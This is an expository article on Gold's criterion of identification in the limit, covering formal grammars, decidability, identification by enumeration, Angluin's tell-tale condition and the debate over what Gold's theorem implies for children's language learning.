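# Learnability in the limit as a criterion of successful learning, and why it is hard to apply

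## Formal languages, grammars and the question of when a learner has succeeded

Identification in the limit is a mathematical criterion for whether a learner can learn a language from examples. The mathematician E. Mark Gold proposed it in the 1960s. The learner receives examples one at a time and, after each, guesses which language they come from. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Formal learning theory grew partly out of this definition, and linguists and philosophers have long argued over what it implies about how children learn to speak. The criterion is exact but hard to apply to any actual learner, because it sets no deadline, no algorithm can always tell whether a guess and the right answer describe the same language, and a trained neural network does not come with a description of the language it has learned.

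### Languages and grammars

The theory starts from an alphabet, which is a fixed, finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of zero or more of these symbols, and the string with zero symbols is called the empty string. A formal language is any set of strings over the alphabet, regardless of what they mean, who uses them or how. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, points out that the symbols can be letters, speech sounds or whole words. A linguist can therefore treat the well-formed sentences of English as a formal language that includes "John sang" but not "John and sang".

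Most languages of interest are infinite, and nobody can write out an infinite set as a list. A grammar is a finite description of a formal language, usually a handful of rewriting rules. Take an alphabet with the single symbol a, and the language of all strings of a's of even length: the empty string, aa, aaaa and so on. This grammar describes it:

S → aaS
S → ε

The arrow means "may be replaced by", ε stands for the empty string, and S is a placeholder that must be gone from the finished string. Starting from S and using S → aaS twice gives aaaaS; S → ε then removes the S and leaves aaaa. Here is another grammar:

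S → aT
S → ε
T → aS

It adds one a at a time and uses a further placeholder, T, to keep track of an odd count. Its rules are different, but it generates the same language. Any language that has a grammar has infinitely many, because one can keep adding rules that don't change the language. So it would be unfair to demand that a learner find the particular grammar that produced its examples. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, an early Stanford dissertation, remarks that this demand is generally neither possible to meet nor desirable. Any grammar for the right language will do, so whoever checks the learner has to compare languages, not just rules.

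Most formal languages have no grammar. A grammar is a finite text, so one could in principle list all grammars, shortest first. No such list can cover all formal languages, because there are as many of them as there are real numbers. Heinz also compares languages to real numbers, noting that a program can produce the digits of π one after another, but that for most real numbers no program can do this. A learner has to output something finite, so Heinz defines a learner as a function from finite sequences of examples to grammars.

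### Three example languages

The even-length strings form a regular language, the simplest kind that matters here. A language is regular if some deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts exactly its strings. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states. It begins in a fixed state and reads the string once, from left to right, using a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting, and rejects it otherwise. A DFA for even length needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each *a* it reads switches it from one to the other, and "even so far" is both the starting state and the accepting one.

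The language a^n b^n consists of all strings of n a's followed by n b's: the empty string, ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. No DFA accepts exactly these strings. If a DFA with k states did, then among the k + 1 strings running from the empty string up to k a's, at least two of different lengths, say i and j, would leave it in the same state. If i b's were then added to each, the DFA would have to accept both strings or reject both. But i a's followed by i b's is in the language, and j a's followed by i b's is not.

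A grammar for a^n b^n is nonetheless very short:

S → aSb
S → ε

Each use of S → aSb puts one a on the left and one b on the right, so their numbers always match. This grammar is context-free, meaning that every rule replaces a single placeholder regardless of what surrounds it. Such grammars describe the context-free languages, which include all regular languages. Noam Chomsky introduced context-free grammars in the 1950s as models of human language, and according to Horning, computer scientists quickly adopted them to define programming languages.

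The Dyck languages, which are the languages of balanced brackets, are also context-free. With one kind of bracket, the rules S → (S)S and S → ε generate the empty string, (), (()) and every other balanced string. A machine with a single counter can check such strings by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and accepting if the count never goes below zero and ends at zero. With two kinds of bracket, counting is not enough, because ({}) is balanced and ({)} is not, even though both contain one pair of each kind. The machine has to store the order of the unclosed brackets, however many there are.

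Heinz reports that the sound patterns of human languages seem to need only finitely many states, whereas some sentence patterns need more. The standard example is English clauses nested inside clauses, as in "the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught squeaked". One construction in Swiss German cannot be generated even by a context-free grammar.

### What an algorithm can settle

An algorithm is a procedure explicit enough for a machine to carry out step by step. Mathematicians usually model the machine as a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer that, as far as anyone knows, can carry out every algorithm. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm gives the right answer to every instance of it in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Undecidability applies to the whole infinite family of instances, many of which may be easy on their own.

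The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D would then stop on its own text exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

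The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. If it does, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. If it runs forever, waiting can never confirm that, because at any moment the program could still stop later. Computer scientists call such a problem semi-decidable, meaning that a search can confirm one of the two answers but never the other.

Comparing two grammars involves the same asymmetry. An algorithm can tell whether a context-free grammar generates a given string, so we can check every string against both grammars, shortest first. This search eventually finds a string on which the grammars disagree if they describe different languages, but it never ends if they describe the same one. For DFAs, another method can decide equivalence without an endless search, but no such method exists for context-free grammars in general.

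### Finitely many examples, infinitely many languages

Many present-day learners are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network is given the beginning of a string and computes a probability for each symbol that might come next, including an end marker. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next symbol and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that symbol more probable, repeating this over a great many strings. On a^n b^n, a well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on b after aaab, and nearly all of it on the end marker after aaabbb, but after aaa it has to divide the probability between a and b. Multiplying the probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so the network defines what Heinz calls a stochastic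 language, an assignment of probabilities to all possible strings. Training produces a list of weights and involves no grammar at any stage, but Heinz still counts neural networks among the learners to which learning theory applies, since they too turn finite experience into a finite description of a language.

A learner has only ever seen finitely many strings. Horning gives an example from the Stanford computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who in 1967 worked from a sample of eight: b, bb, aa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba and aabb. Feldman inferred a grammar that generates all eight and infinitely many others. It is neither the only such grammar nor the shortest. Every string in the sample contains an even number of a's, which could be the rule, but every string also contains either no a's or exactly two, and none is longer than five symbols. The set of just these eight strings is also a formal language.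 More examples would rule out some of these candidates but still leave infinitely many.

This difficulty is closely related to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined before that time equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A similar example for strings would be a language that matches a^n b^n up to a thousand a's and requires twice as many b's as a's beyond that. A learner that has seen only short strings has the same evidence for both languages.

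One response is to judge the method that produces the guesses rather than any single guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this to the emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they are grue for some switching time. A method that conjectures "green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then conjectures the matching switching time, ends up with the truth in every case. A method that always expects the switch right after the latest observation never settles on one conjecture if all emeralds are green. This is a reason to prefer the first method, even though the evidence at any given moment favours neither conjecture. The first method still gives no signal when it has reached the truth, which the entry describes with a phrase from William James, "no bell tolls".

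Horning saw that the informal standard for judging learning methods is useless. He suspected that most people implicitly want a device that always gives the answer they themselves think best, and nobody can tell when a device has met that standard. A well-formed problem has to specify the class of grammars the learner chooses from, the form of the data, a measure of which hypothesis is best, and the performance required. One could require the learner to stop at some finite time with the correct answer, or only to settle on it without ever stopping. Weaker requirements are that the learner eventually discard each wrong answer, or that the probability of the correct answer approach one. Heinz, writing four decades later, thinks that the quarrel between "statistical" and "symbolic" accounts of learning is misplaced, and that the real disagreement is over which of these standards, and which kinds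 of experience, should count.

### Where Gold's question came from

The problem came from the linguistics of the 1950s. In 1957 Chomsky described the strongest demand one could make of a linguistic theory, that it provide a "discovery procedure" for mechanically turning a body of utterances into a grammar. He thought this demand unreasonable, yet in the same year he and the psychologist George Miller wrote a conference paper on whether any procedure could infer a grammar from a finite set of observations. According to Levelt's *What Became of LAD?* (1975), they never published it, and Miller lost all his copies. LAD stands for "language acquisition device", the name the idea took when Chomsky applied it to children. The device takes in utterances and puts out a grammar, and a description of it would be a hypothesis about what a child brings to the task from birth.

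Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, was the first to take up the challenge. His 1959 method, which Horning describes in detail, looks for parts of a string that can repeat. Given aabb, the learner might remove the outer a and b and ask a teacher whether the remaining string, ab, is acceptable. If it is, the learner asks about aaabbb, then aaaabbbb, and so on "for enough cases of repetition to be reasonably certain", though the method doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

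Five years later, in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) took a far more general approach, treating induction as the continuation of a long sequence of symbols. In one version of the theory, each sequence has a prior probability that depends on how short an input will make a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) print that sequence. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that this approach has recently regained attention because several researchers hope it will help explain why deep learning works.

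Gold came to the criterion through the theory of computation. A decision procedure normally has to halt with its answer. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, asked which problems become solvable if an algorithm may instead keep guessing forever, as long as all its guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. Hilary Putnam independently had nearly the same idea, and the two papers appeared side by side in the same issue of a logic journal. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, lets a machine "change its mind" any finite number of times and does not require that anyone can tell when it has finished.

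This concession makes the halting problem solvable in the limit. The procedure guesses "runs forever", runs the program, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right for every program, though an observer who still sees "runs forever" can never be sure that the answer is final. But no guessing procedure of this kind can settle, for every program, whether it stops on every possible input.

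Gold had already applied the idea to languages in a 1964 report for the RAND Corporation, "Language identification in the limit", and he published a journal article with the same title in 1967. Horning says that Gold's work grew out of an interest in how a child, or a linguist, learns a language, and he considered it complementary to Solomonoff's. Solomonoff wanted the best answer given the evidence so far, without asking whether the answers would ever converge on the truth, while Gold required convergence but did not ask how soon it would happen. Linguists were slow to notice Gold's work, and Levelt complains that they barely communicated with the computer scientists working on grammatical inference. According to *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), Gold's definition remained popular among computer scientists until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant proposed a rival, "probably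 approximately correct" learning, which requires only that the learner be very likely to end up nearly right.

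## Gold's definition of identification in the limit

Gold's definition applies to a whole class of languages, which someone has to fix before the first example arrives. A class C is identifiable in the limit from text (an infinite sequence of examples that leaves out no string of the language) if there is one learner M such that, for every language L in C and every text for L, there is a time after which all of M's guesses are the same grammar, and that grammar describes L. In symbols, with t for a text for L, t₁, t₂ and so on for its strings, and g for a grammar:

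∃M ∀L ∈ C ∀t ∃g ∃n₀ ∀n ≥ n₀: M(t₁, …, tₙ) = g, and g describes L

The order of the quantifiers matters. Since "there is a learner" comes first, a single learner has to succeed on every language in C without being told which one it is facing. The time n₀ comes after the text, so it may be ten examples on one text and ten billion on another, with no upper limit. The grammar g also comes after the text, so a learner may settle on different grammars for the same language when the strings arrive in a different order, as long as it always settles on a correct one.

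The definition places no requirements on how a learner behaves on languages outside C. A learner that succeeds on every regular language identifies the regular languages, even if it responds to a text for the non-regular language a^n b^n with nonsense or never stops changing its guess. Gold required the learner to be an algorithm. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, allows any function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, because Gold's best-known negative result holds even without this requirement.

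### Text and informant

A text for a language contains every string of the language at least once and no other string. One text for a^n b^n begins ε, ab, aabb, aaabbb and continues in order of length; another begins aabb, aabb, ε, aaaaabbbbb. A text for a finite language has to repeat strings, and the only text for the language {ab} is ab repeated forever. The empty language has no text, and Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, leave it out of their survey for technical convenience. They also point out that a text can be so irregular that no algorithm could produce it, and the learner has to succeed on those texts too.

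Shafer explains that completeness is required for fairness, because if the teacher withheld ab forever, the learner could not find out that ab belongs to the language. The teacher has no other obligation to the learner and, in particular, never comments on a guess.

Gold's other form of data is the informant, an infinite sequence of all strings over the alphabet, each labelled as in or out of the language. For a^n b^n, an informant might begin with ε (in), a (out), b (out), aa (out), ab (in). The definition of identification from an informant is the one above with "text" replaced by "informant".

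Gold distinguished three kinds of informant, which present strings in any order, in a fixed standard order, or at the learner's request. Johnson reports that all three allow learners to identify the same classes. Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018), in *Learning from Informants*, show why the order makes no difference. A learner that needs the standard order can handle any other order by holding each string's label until it has the labels of all strings earlier in the standard order. It then makes the same guesses, only later, and the definition has no penalty for lateness.

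### How a learner names a language

Gold allowed two kinds of guess, which he called naming relations. A tester is a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language. A generator is a program that prints the strings of the language one after another, so that each eventually appears. Anyone with a tester can build a generator by running through all strings and printing those the tester accepts. The reverse does not work in general, because a generator that has not yet printed a string may still print it later. A learner that succeeds with testers can therefore also succeed with generators, as Johnson notes, but a learner that succeeds with generators cannot always succeed with testers.

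The distinction between testers and generators hardly matters for context-free grammars, because membership is decidable and the same grammar can therefore serve as both. Shafer simplifies further by letting the learner output a number, as in "language no. 17", which refers to a list agreed beforehand. There must be a single algorithm that takes any number i and any string w and decides whether w is in the i-th language. Lange and colleagues call such a list an indexed family. The regular languages form one, as do the context-free languages. Lange and colleagues add, crediting Gold, that if some learner can identify a class from text using one of its possible lists, some learner can do so using any other.

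### Identification by enumeration

Gold's standard method for showing that a class is identifiable is almost embarrassingly simple. It needs a list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on that contains every language in the class, along with the membership algorithm just described. After each labelled example the learner does the following:

1. It goes back to the start of the list.
2. It checks each language in turn against all the examples so far. A language fits if it contains every string labelled in and no string labelled out.
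3. It guesses the first language that fits.

The method is an algorithm because each check involves finitely many membership questions and the search always ends. The search ends at the latest when it reaches the target language, which is on the list and fits whatever the informant presents.

To prove that the method succeeds from any informant, let L be the target and let k be the first position on the list at which L occurs. Each earlier language Lᵢ differs from L, so some string wᵢ belongs to exactly one of the two. The informant eventually presents every string, including wᵢ, with its correct label, and from then on Lᵢ does not fit. Since only k − 1 languages come before position k, there is a time n₀ after which none of them fits. Lₖ always fits because it is the target, so the learner guesses k after every example beyond n₀. The target and the informant were arbitrary, so the method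 identifies the whole class.

The proof shows slightly more than the definition requires. The guesses only move down the list, so the learner changes its guess at most k − 1 times and never returns to one it has abandoned. The learner also never has to determine whether two hypotheses describe the same language. If the target appears at positions 5, 12 and 300, the learner stops at 5, and the later duplicates make no difference. This matters for context-free grammars, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether two of them generate the same language. Anyone who wants to check the learner's final guess against a different grammar for the target still faces that problem.

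The method is also hopelessly slow on any realistic list, but nothing in Gold's definition counts against it for that.

### A run on six languages

Take strings of a's and b's and this list of six hypotheses:

1. all strings
2. all strings of even length
3. all strings with equally many a's and b's, in any order
4. all balanced strings, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one
5. a^n b^n
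6. only ε, ab and aabb

Let the target be a^n b^n, and let the informant present the strings in order of length and alphabetically within each length.

| Example | String | Label | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | in | 1 |
| 2 | a | out | 2 |
| 3 | b | out | 2 |
| 4 | aa | out | 3 |
| 5 | ab | in | 3 |
| 6 | ba | out | 4 |
| 7 | bb | out | 4 |
| 8–15 | the eight strings of length 3 | out | 4 |
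| 16–18 | aaaa, aaab, aaba | out | 4 |
| 19 | aabb | in | 4 |
| 20 | abaa | out | 4 |
| 21 | abab | out | 5 |
| 22 onwards | all remaining strings | in or out | 5 |

The learner changes its guess for the last time at example 21, because abab is balanced but is not of the form a^n b^n. All four changes follow a string labelled out. Each language on the list contains the next one, so a string labelled in never rules out a guess here.

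This is why the same learner fails on a text. Every string of a^n b^n also belongs to hypothesis 1, so no text for a^n b^n can contradict it, and the learner guesses "all strings" forever. The proof fails at wᵢ because, if Lᵢ strictly contains the target, the only strings that could rule it out lie outside the target and never appear in a text.

With six languages, reversing the list so that the smallest comes first solves this problem. On the text ε, ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, the learner then guesses hypothesis 6 three times, switches to a^n b^n at aaabbb and stays there. Reversing the list no longer works if the class also includes, for every larger bound, the language containing only the strings of a^n b^n up to that bound. All these bounded languages are smaller than a^n b^n, which would have to come after infinitely many others and so has no place on the list. No other learner can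 identify every language in this class either, by a theorem of Gold's that Johnson restates for every class containing such a growing chain of languages and its union.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin adapted enumeration to text in 1980. In her version, each language has a finite set of its own strings, and the learner may guess that language only after all of them have appeared. For suitable classes of languages, this prevents the learner from settling permanently on a language that is too large. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) builds on this method. Its algorithm also outputs the smallest number on the list that passes, and differs from Angluin's only in also checking some extra information that accompanies each string.

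Gold found a stranger way to make enumeration work on text. Suppose a program produces the text, and every loop in the program has a length fixed before it starts. Such programs compute the primitive recursive functions. They always stop, and one can list them all. The learner goes through the list and guesses the first program whose outputs match the text so far, string by string and in order. By the same proof as before, it settles on a program that produces exactly this text, and that program is a generator for the language. A learner can therefore identify every language that has a generator. The result depends on naming languages by generators, because Gold's negative theorem applies even to texts of this kind when the learner must name testers. Johnson classes the result as an anomaly and sees no interesting psychological interpretation of it, which seems fair because the learner identifies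 the language by working out the teacher's routine for presenting it.

### Stricter and looser criteria

Several other criteria resemble Gold's closely enough that people confuse them with it.

Finite identification is stricter because the learner makes only one guess, which must be correct, though it may see any finite number of examples first. In the run above, hypothesis 6 still fits the data long after the learner has settled on a^n b^n. Example 71, aaabbb labelled "in", rules out hypothesis 6 and leaves a^n b^n as the only one of the six that fits. A learner that waited until then could make its one guess correctly. Waiting until only one hypothesis fits works from an informant for any finite class of different languages. It can also work for infinite classes, even from text. For instance, if no two languages in the class share a string, one example is enough.

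If the class contains all the bounded versions of a^n b^n, the learner can no longer become certain of a^n b^n by waiting for more examples. Any finite set of labelled strings that fits a^n b^n also fits a version that stops just beyond the longest string seen so far, so a learner that committed to a^n b^n would be wrong on some other informant with the same beginning. Identification by enumeration still succeeds. If the target stops at three a's, the learner guesses a^n b^n until example 271, where aaaabbbb is labelled as outside the language, and then switches permanently to the right hypothesis. The class is therefore identifiable in the limit but not finitely identifiable.

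One can also loosen Gold's criterion by requiring the learner's guesses to converge only in meaning. A learner is behaviourally correct if, after some finite time, all its guesses describe the target, even if its grammar keeps changing. Suppose a learner finds the rules S → aSb and S → ε, then adds S → aaSbb, S → aaaSbbb, and so on, one rule with each new example. All these grammars generate a^n b^n, but the learner never settles on one, so it fails by Gold's definition. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online exposition of the theory, ranks finite identification as the most demanding criterion and behaviourally correct learning as the least.

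The looser criterion makes more classes learnable, even from an informant. Mohrin (2025), in *Behaviorally Correct Learning from Informants*, proves this with languages that contain their own descriptions. The languages are sets of numbers, and every number is also the code of a program. The learner guesses the program whose code is the largest number it has seen in the language. The class consists of all languages on which this method works. Some of them are infinite, and each of their members is the code of a different program for the same language, so the learner is always right but never settles on one program.

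Mohrin shows that no algorithm, however clever, can settle on one program for each language in the class. The proof assumes that some algorithm does and builds a language to make it fail, adding a new number whenever this makes the algorithm change its guess. If that goes on forever, the result is an infinite language in the class on which the algorithm changes its guess infinitely often. If it stops, there are two ways to add one last number, each giving a different language in the class, and the algorithm converges to the same guess for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

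The example has to be contrived. Lange and colleagues show that, for learning from text, the extra power of behaviourally correct learning disappears when the guesses come from a list with a membership algorithm, as DFAs and context-free grammars do. Their proof turns a behaviourally correct learner into one that settles on a single guess. The new learner keeps its old guess as long as that guess contains all the examples so far and agrees with the original learner's latest guess on the first n strings over the alphabet, where n grows with each example. Otherwise it adopts the latest guess. Once the original learner's guesses are all correct, a correct old guess always passes this test, and a wrong one eventually disagrees with them on some string. The new learner never has to decide whether two grammars are equivalent.

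This is why it does no harm that *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) states Gold's criterion without requiring a single final grammar, only that all guesses after some point describe the right language. Aschenbach and colleagues studied intermediate cases, in which the learner may alternate forever among a fixed number of correct descriptions. When learning from an informant, this gives no advantage over settling on one description, however large the fixed number is, but allowing an unlimited number does.

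Another relaxation tolerates errors. The learner still settles on one grammar, but the grammar may be wrong about a certain number of strings, counting both those it wrongly includes and those it wrongly leaves out. Aschenbach and colleagues show that, from an informant, each additional error allowed makes further classes learnable. An informant eventually reveals every error. A learner that can compute whether its guess includes a given string can therefore compare the guess with the labels and fix all the errors with finitely many corrections. The additional classes become learnable only because a guess may be a program for which the learner cannot make this comparison.

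Counting errors is also an odd way to measure closeness. If the target language is a^n b^n, a grammar that omits only ab has one error, while a grammar that is correct up to a million a's and generates nothing longer has infinitely many, though no one is likely ever to encounter them. And if any finite number of errors is acceptable, a learner that always guesses the empty language succeeds on every finite language.

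A guess fits the data, or is consistent, if it contradicts none of the examples so far. A learner can guess consistently at every step without learning the language. For example, on a text for a^n b^n, a learner that guesses exactly the set of strings seen so far is always consistent, but it is always wrong and never settles on a guess. A learner that always guesses "all strings" is also consistent and settles at once, but its guess is still wrong.

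If a learner's guesses always fit the data and eventually stop changing, then its final guess is correct when it learns from an informant, because otherwise the informant would eventually present a string on which the guess and the target differ. When it learns from a text, the final guess is only guaranteed to contain the target.

Gold's definition also does not require the guesses to fit the data. A learner that guesses arbitrarily for the first million examples and then switches to enumeration still identifies its class. According to Aschenbach and colleagues, requiring every guess to fit the data makes some otherwise learnable classes unlearnable, even from an informant. Identification by enumeration always produces guesses that fit, so it cannot work for these classes, which means that no list with a single membership algorithm contains all the languages in any one of them.

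### Two awkward successes

Any single language can be identified in the limit, because a learner can ignore its examples and always output a grammar for that language. This learner satisfies the definition on every text, with n₀ = 1. But the definition is meant for classes of languages, and it requires one learner to identify every language in the class. If the quantifiers were reversed so that each language could have its own learner, every class would be learnable in this way. With the quantifiers in Gold's order, the constant learner fails as soon as the class contains a second language.

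So it makes no sense to call a particular language unlearnable in Gold's sense, however complicated its grammar. Johnson finds this mistake in *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, which suggests that relative clauses may be the sort of thing that makes a language unlearnable according to Gold. Whether a class is learnable depends on how its languages relate to each other. Its size alone doesn't settle the question, since even an infinite class can be learnable if no two of its languages share a string.

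In the second case, the learner is right without knowing it, a possibility that *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) also notes. In the run above, with the bounded languages added to the class, the learner is right from example 21 onwards, but its evidence never rules out all the alternatives.

Lange and colleagues state that in general it is undecidable whether the learner has reached its final guess. The halting problem shows that this is so even for an outside observer who has the full code of both the learner and the teacher that presents the examples. Take a learner for finite languages that always guesses the set of strings seen so far. Choose any program P, and let the teacher present ε at each step until P stops, and ab at every step after that. If P never stops, this is a text for {ε}; if it does, it is a text for {ε, ab}. The learner identifies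 the language in both cases. But while it is guessing {ε}, that guess is final if and only if P runs forever. To tell whether the learning is over for every choice of P, the observer would therefore have to solve the halting problem.

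## Which classes of languages can be identified, and what this implies for children and language models

With an informant, a learner can use enumeration to identify any class whose languages can be listed and that has a membership algorithm. But Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify from text a class he called superfinite, meaning one that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The regular languages are superfinite, since a DFA can accept any finite set of strings, and so are the context-free languages.

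The class of all finite languages can be identified in the limit. A learner that always guesses the set of strings seen so far is right once every string in the language has appeared. If even one infinite language is added to the class, no learner can identify all the languages in the class from example strings alone.

### A text that deceives any learner

Let the infinite language be a^n b^n, and let M be any learner that identifies every finite language. The proof constructs a text for a^n b^n on which M never stops changing its guess:

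1. Present ε over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {ε}, which M identifies, so after some finite number of repetitions M guesses {ε}. Stop there.
2. Present ab over and over. The whole sequence, continued in this way, would be a text for {ε, ab}, so M eventually guesses {ε, ab}. Stop again.
3. Do the same with aabb until M guesses {ε, ab, aabb}, then with aaabbb, and so on through the language.

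Each stage ends after finitely many examples, so every string of a^n b^n eventually appears, and no other string does. The stages in sequence therefore form a text for a^n b^n. But M guesses a new finite language at the end of every stage, so it never settles on one guess. Any learner therefore fails either on a^n b^n or on some finite language.

M is a fixed function, so M alone determines the whole text in advance. The proof only needs this text to exist, as Johnson points out, so the teacher doesn't have to watch the learner and react. The proof holds regardless of M's speed, memory or method.

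### Gold's results for each kind of data

Gold considered a series of language classes, each containing the ones before it, and asked which of them a learner can identify from which kinds of data. The table follows the summary in Johnson's appendix.

| Class | Text | Text from a primitive recursive program, learner names generators | Informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | yes | yes | yes |
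| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | no | yes | yes |
| Regular languages | no | yes | yes |
| Context-free languages | no | yes | yes |
| Context-sensitive languages | no | yes | yes |
| Primitive recursive languages | no | yes | yes |
| Decidable languages | no | yes | no |
| All languages that have a generator | no | yes | no |

Context-sensitive grammars have rules that may depend on the symbols around the placeholder. A language is primitive recursive if a primitive recursive program can decide whether a string belongs to it. A learner that identifies a class also identifies every class contained in it, so within a column the answer can change from yes to no only once.

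The results for text are the same whether the strings come in an arbitrary order or in an order that some algorithm produces. The column for primitive recursive programs shows the anomaly described earlier, in which the learner works out the program that generates the text.

With an informant, a learner can identify the class of primitive recursive languages but not the class of all decidable languages. Enumeration needs a list of languages with a single algorithm that decides membership in any of them. No such list contains every decidable language, because given any such list, one can define a decidable language that differs from the first language on the first string, from the second on the second string, and so on. Gold showed that no other method can identify all decidable languages either.

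### Locking sequences and tell-tales

Gold's theorem covers only some of the classes that no learner can identify from text. In 1980 Dana Angluin found a condition that covers all of them, at least among classes that have a list with a membership algorithm. Her condition builds on the locking sequence, an idea that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. A locking sequence is a finite sequence of strings from a language L after which the learner M guesses L and never changes its guess, whatever further strings of L it receives.

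If M identifies L, then L has a locking sequence for M. Suppose it had none. Then after any finite sequence of strings from L, some further strings from L would make M change its guess. One could build a text for L by taking its strings one by one and inserting, after each, more strings from L that change M's guess. M would never settle on this text, so it would not identify L.

Shafer uses this to prove Gold's theorem in a few lines. Suppose M identifies an infinite language L, and let F be the finite set of strings in a locking sequence for M on L. The locking sequence followed by endless repetitions of its first string is a text for F, but M keeps guessing L, so it fails to identify F. M also fails on every other finite language that contains F and lies inside L. A learner that identifies even one infinite language therefore fails to identify infinitely many finite ones.

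If M identifies a class containing L, no language in that class can contain F and be a proper subset of L. A text for such a language could begin with the locking sequence, and M would then guess L forever. Angluin called a finite subset of L with this property a tell-tale. She proved that a learner can identify a class from text if and only if every language in the class has a tell-tale and an algorithm can list the strings of each one. The algorithm doesn't have to signal when it has listed them all.

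In one half of the proof, the learner uses Angluin's version of enumeration. It guesses the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale strings listed so far are all among those examples. Suppose a wrong language K comes before the target on the list. If the target has a string that K lacks, this string eventually appears and rules K out. Otherwise K strictly contains the target, so K's tell-tale must include a string outside the target, because no language on the list can contain K's tell-tale and lie strictly inside K. This string never appears in the text, so the learner rejects K permanently once the algorithm has listed the string.

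A class adapted from Shafer's lecture notes meets the condition. For each n ≥ 1, it contains the language of all non-empty strings of a's except the one of length n. None of these languages is a subset of another, so any one string of a language can serve as its tell-tale. The learner guesses that the shortest string it has not yet seen is the missing one. If the missing string has length 5, the guess is correct and stays correct once the strings of lengths 1 to 4 have all appeared.

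If we add the language of all non-empty strings of a's, no learner can identify the enlarged class. Any finite set of these strings leaves some string out, and the language that lacks only that string contains the set and lies strictly inside the new language. The new language therefore has no tell-tale. Gold's theorem does not cover this class, which contains no finite languages and not even a growing chain of languages.

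Many useful classes meet the condition. One sufficient property is what Angluin called finite thickness: each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. A tell-tale for a language L can then consist of any string s in L, plus one string from L that is missing from each language in the class that contains s and lies strictly inside L. This set is finite because only finitely many languages in the class contain s.

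A small change to a class can determine whether a learner can identify it. Lange and colleagues describe a class of regular languages that Angluin studied, each given by an expression that joins symbols and marks some parts as repeatable. If marked parts must occur at least once, every string has at least as many symbols as its expression, so the class has finite thickness and a learner can identify it. If marked parts may also be missing, a learner can identify the class only if the alphabet has a single symbol.

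A pattern language consists of all strings that match a given pattern. The pattern xabx, for example, matches all strings that begin and end with the same non-empty string and have ab in between. Angluin showed that the class of pattern languages is identifiable in the limit. For many years, no one knew whether this remains true if variables such as x may also stand for the empty string. Daniel Reidenbach then proved that, for several alphabet sizes, it does not.

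### The argument for innate knowledge

The theorem became well known in psychology, where it had what one psychologist called a "chilling effect". Many people took it to support the view that children are born knowing something about language. Johnson reconstructs their reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

1. A child with no built-in restrictions would have to choose from a class that no learner can identify from text.
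2. Children hear sentences but get no usable corrections, so their data amount to a text.
3. Learning a language means identifying it in the limit on every text.
4. Children do learn their languages.
5. So something must restrict the languages a child considers. As this restriction has to work from an early age and looks too complicated to learn, it must be innate.

Gold's theorem would apply to a child who considered every formal language, because that class is superfinite. But it doesn't show that the class of human languages is unlearnable. Linguists usually treat human languages as infinite, and a class without finite languages is not superfinite. The class could still be unlearnable because it contains an infinite growing chain of languages together with their union, or because it lacks tell-tales for some other reason, but nobody has described the possible human languages precisely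 enough to check.

The restriction that the theorem requires is also weak. Consider a learner that guesses a^n b^n once it has seen ε, ab and aabb, and before that guesses just the strings it has seen. It gets the finite language {ε, ab, aabb} wrong because it generalizes, even though it has no rule against finite languages. Any learner that identifies an infinite language must likewise fail on some finite language. The restriction need not come from anything specific to language, since a general preference for simple patterns also limits which languages a learner can identify. Johnson notes that innateness is not part of Gold's model either.

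Gold's negative theorem covers every learner, including biased and forgetful ones. A bias changes which languages a learner identifies, but no bias lets it identify every language in a superfinite class. Suppose a child drops a larger language in favour of a smaller one after hearing 1,000 sentences in a row that the smaller one also allows. A deceptive text exists for this child too. Several critics have argued that the theorem does not apply to children, who they say differ from the learner Gold had in mind. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff described Gold's learner as unbiased, and Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar. Johnson suspects that these critics were thinking of identification by enumeration, which Gold used only to show that certain classes are learnable.

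In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), Terrence Deacon blamed the layered structure of sentences for making the rules of a language unlearnable, but the finite languages that M has to guess in Gold's proof are very simple. Johnson found much the same mistake in *Rethinking Innateness*.

Children say "goed" and "don't giggle me", which they rarely hear from adults. According to Shafer, they eventually stop making such errors, even though they get little correction and tend to ignore what they do get. Since correction plays such a small role, it is reasonable to treat children's data as mostly positive. But some authors go further and claim that without corrections a child could never give up a rule that allows ungrammatical sentences.

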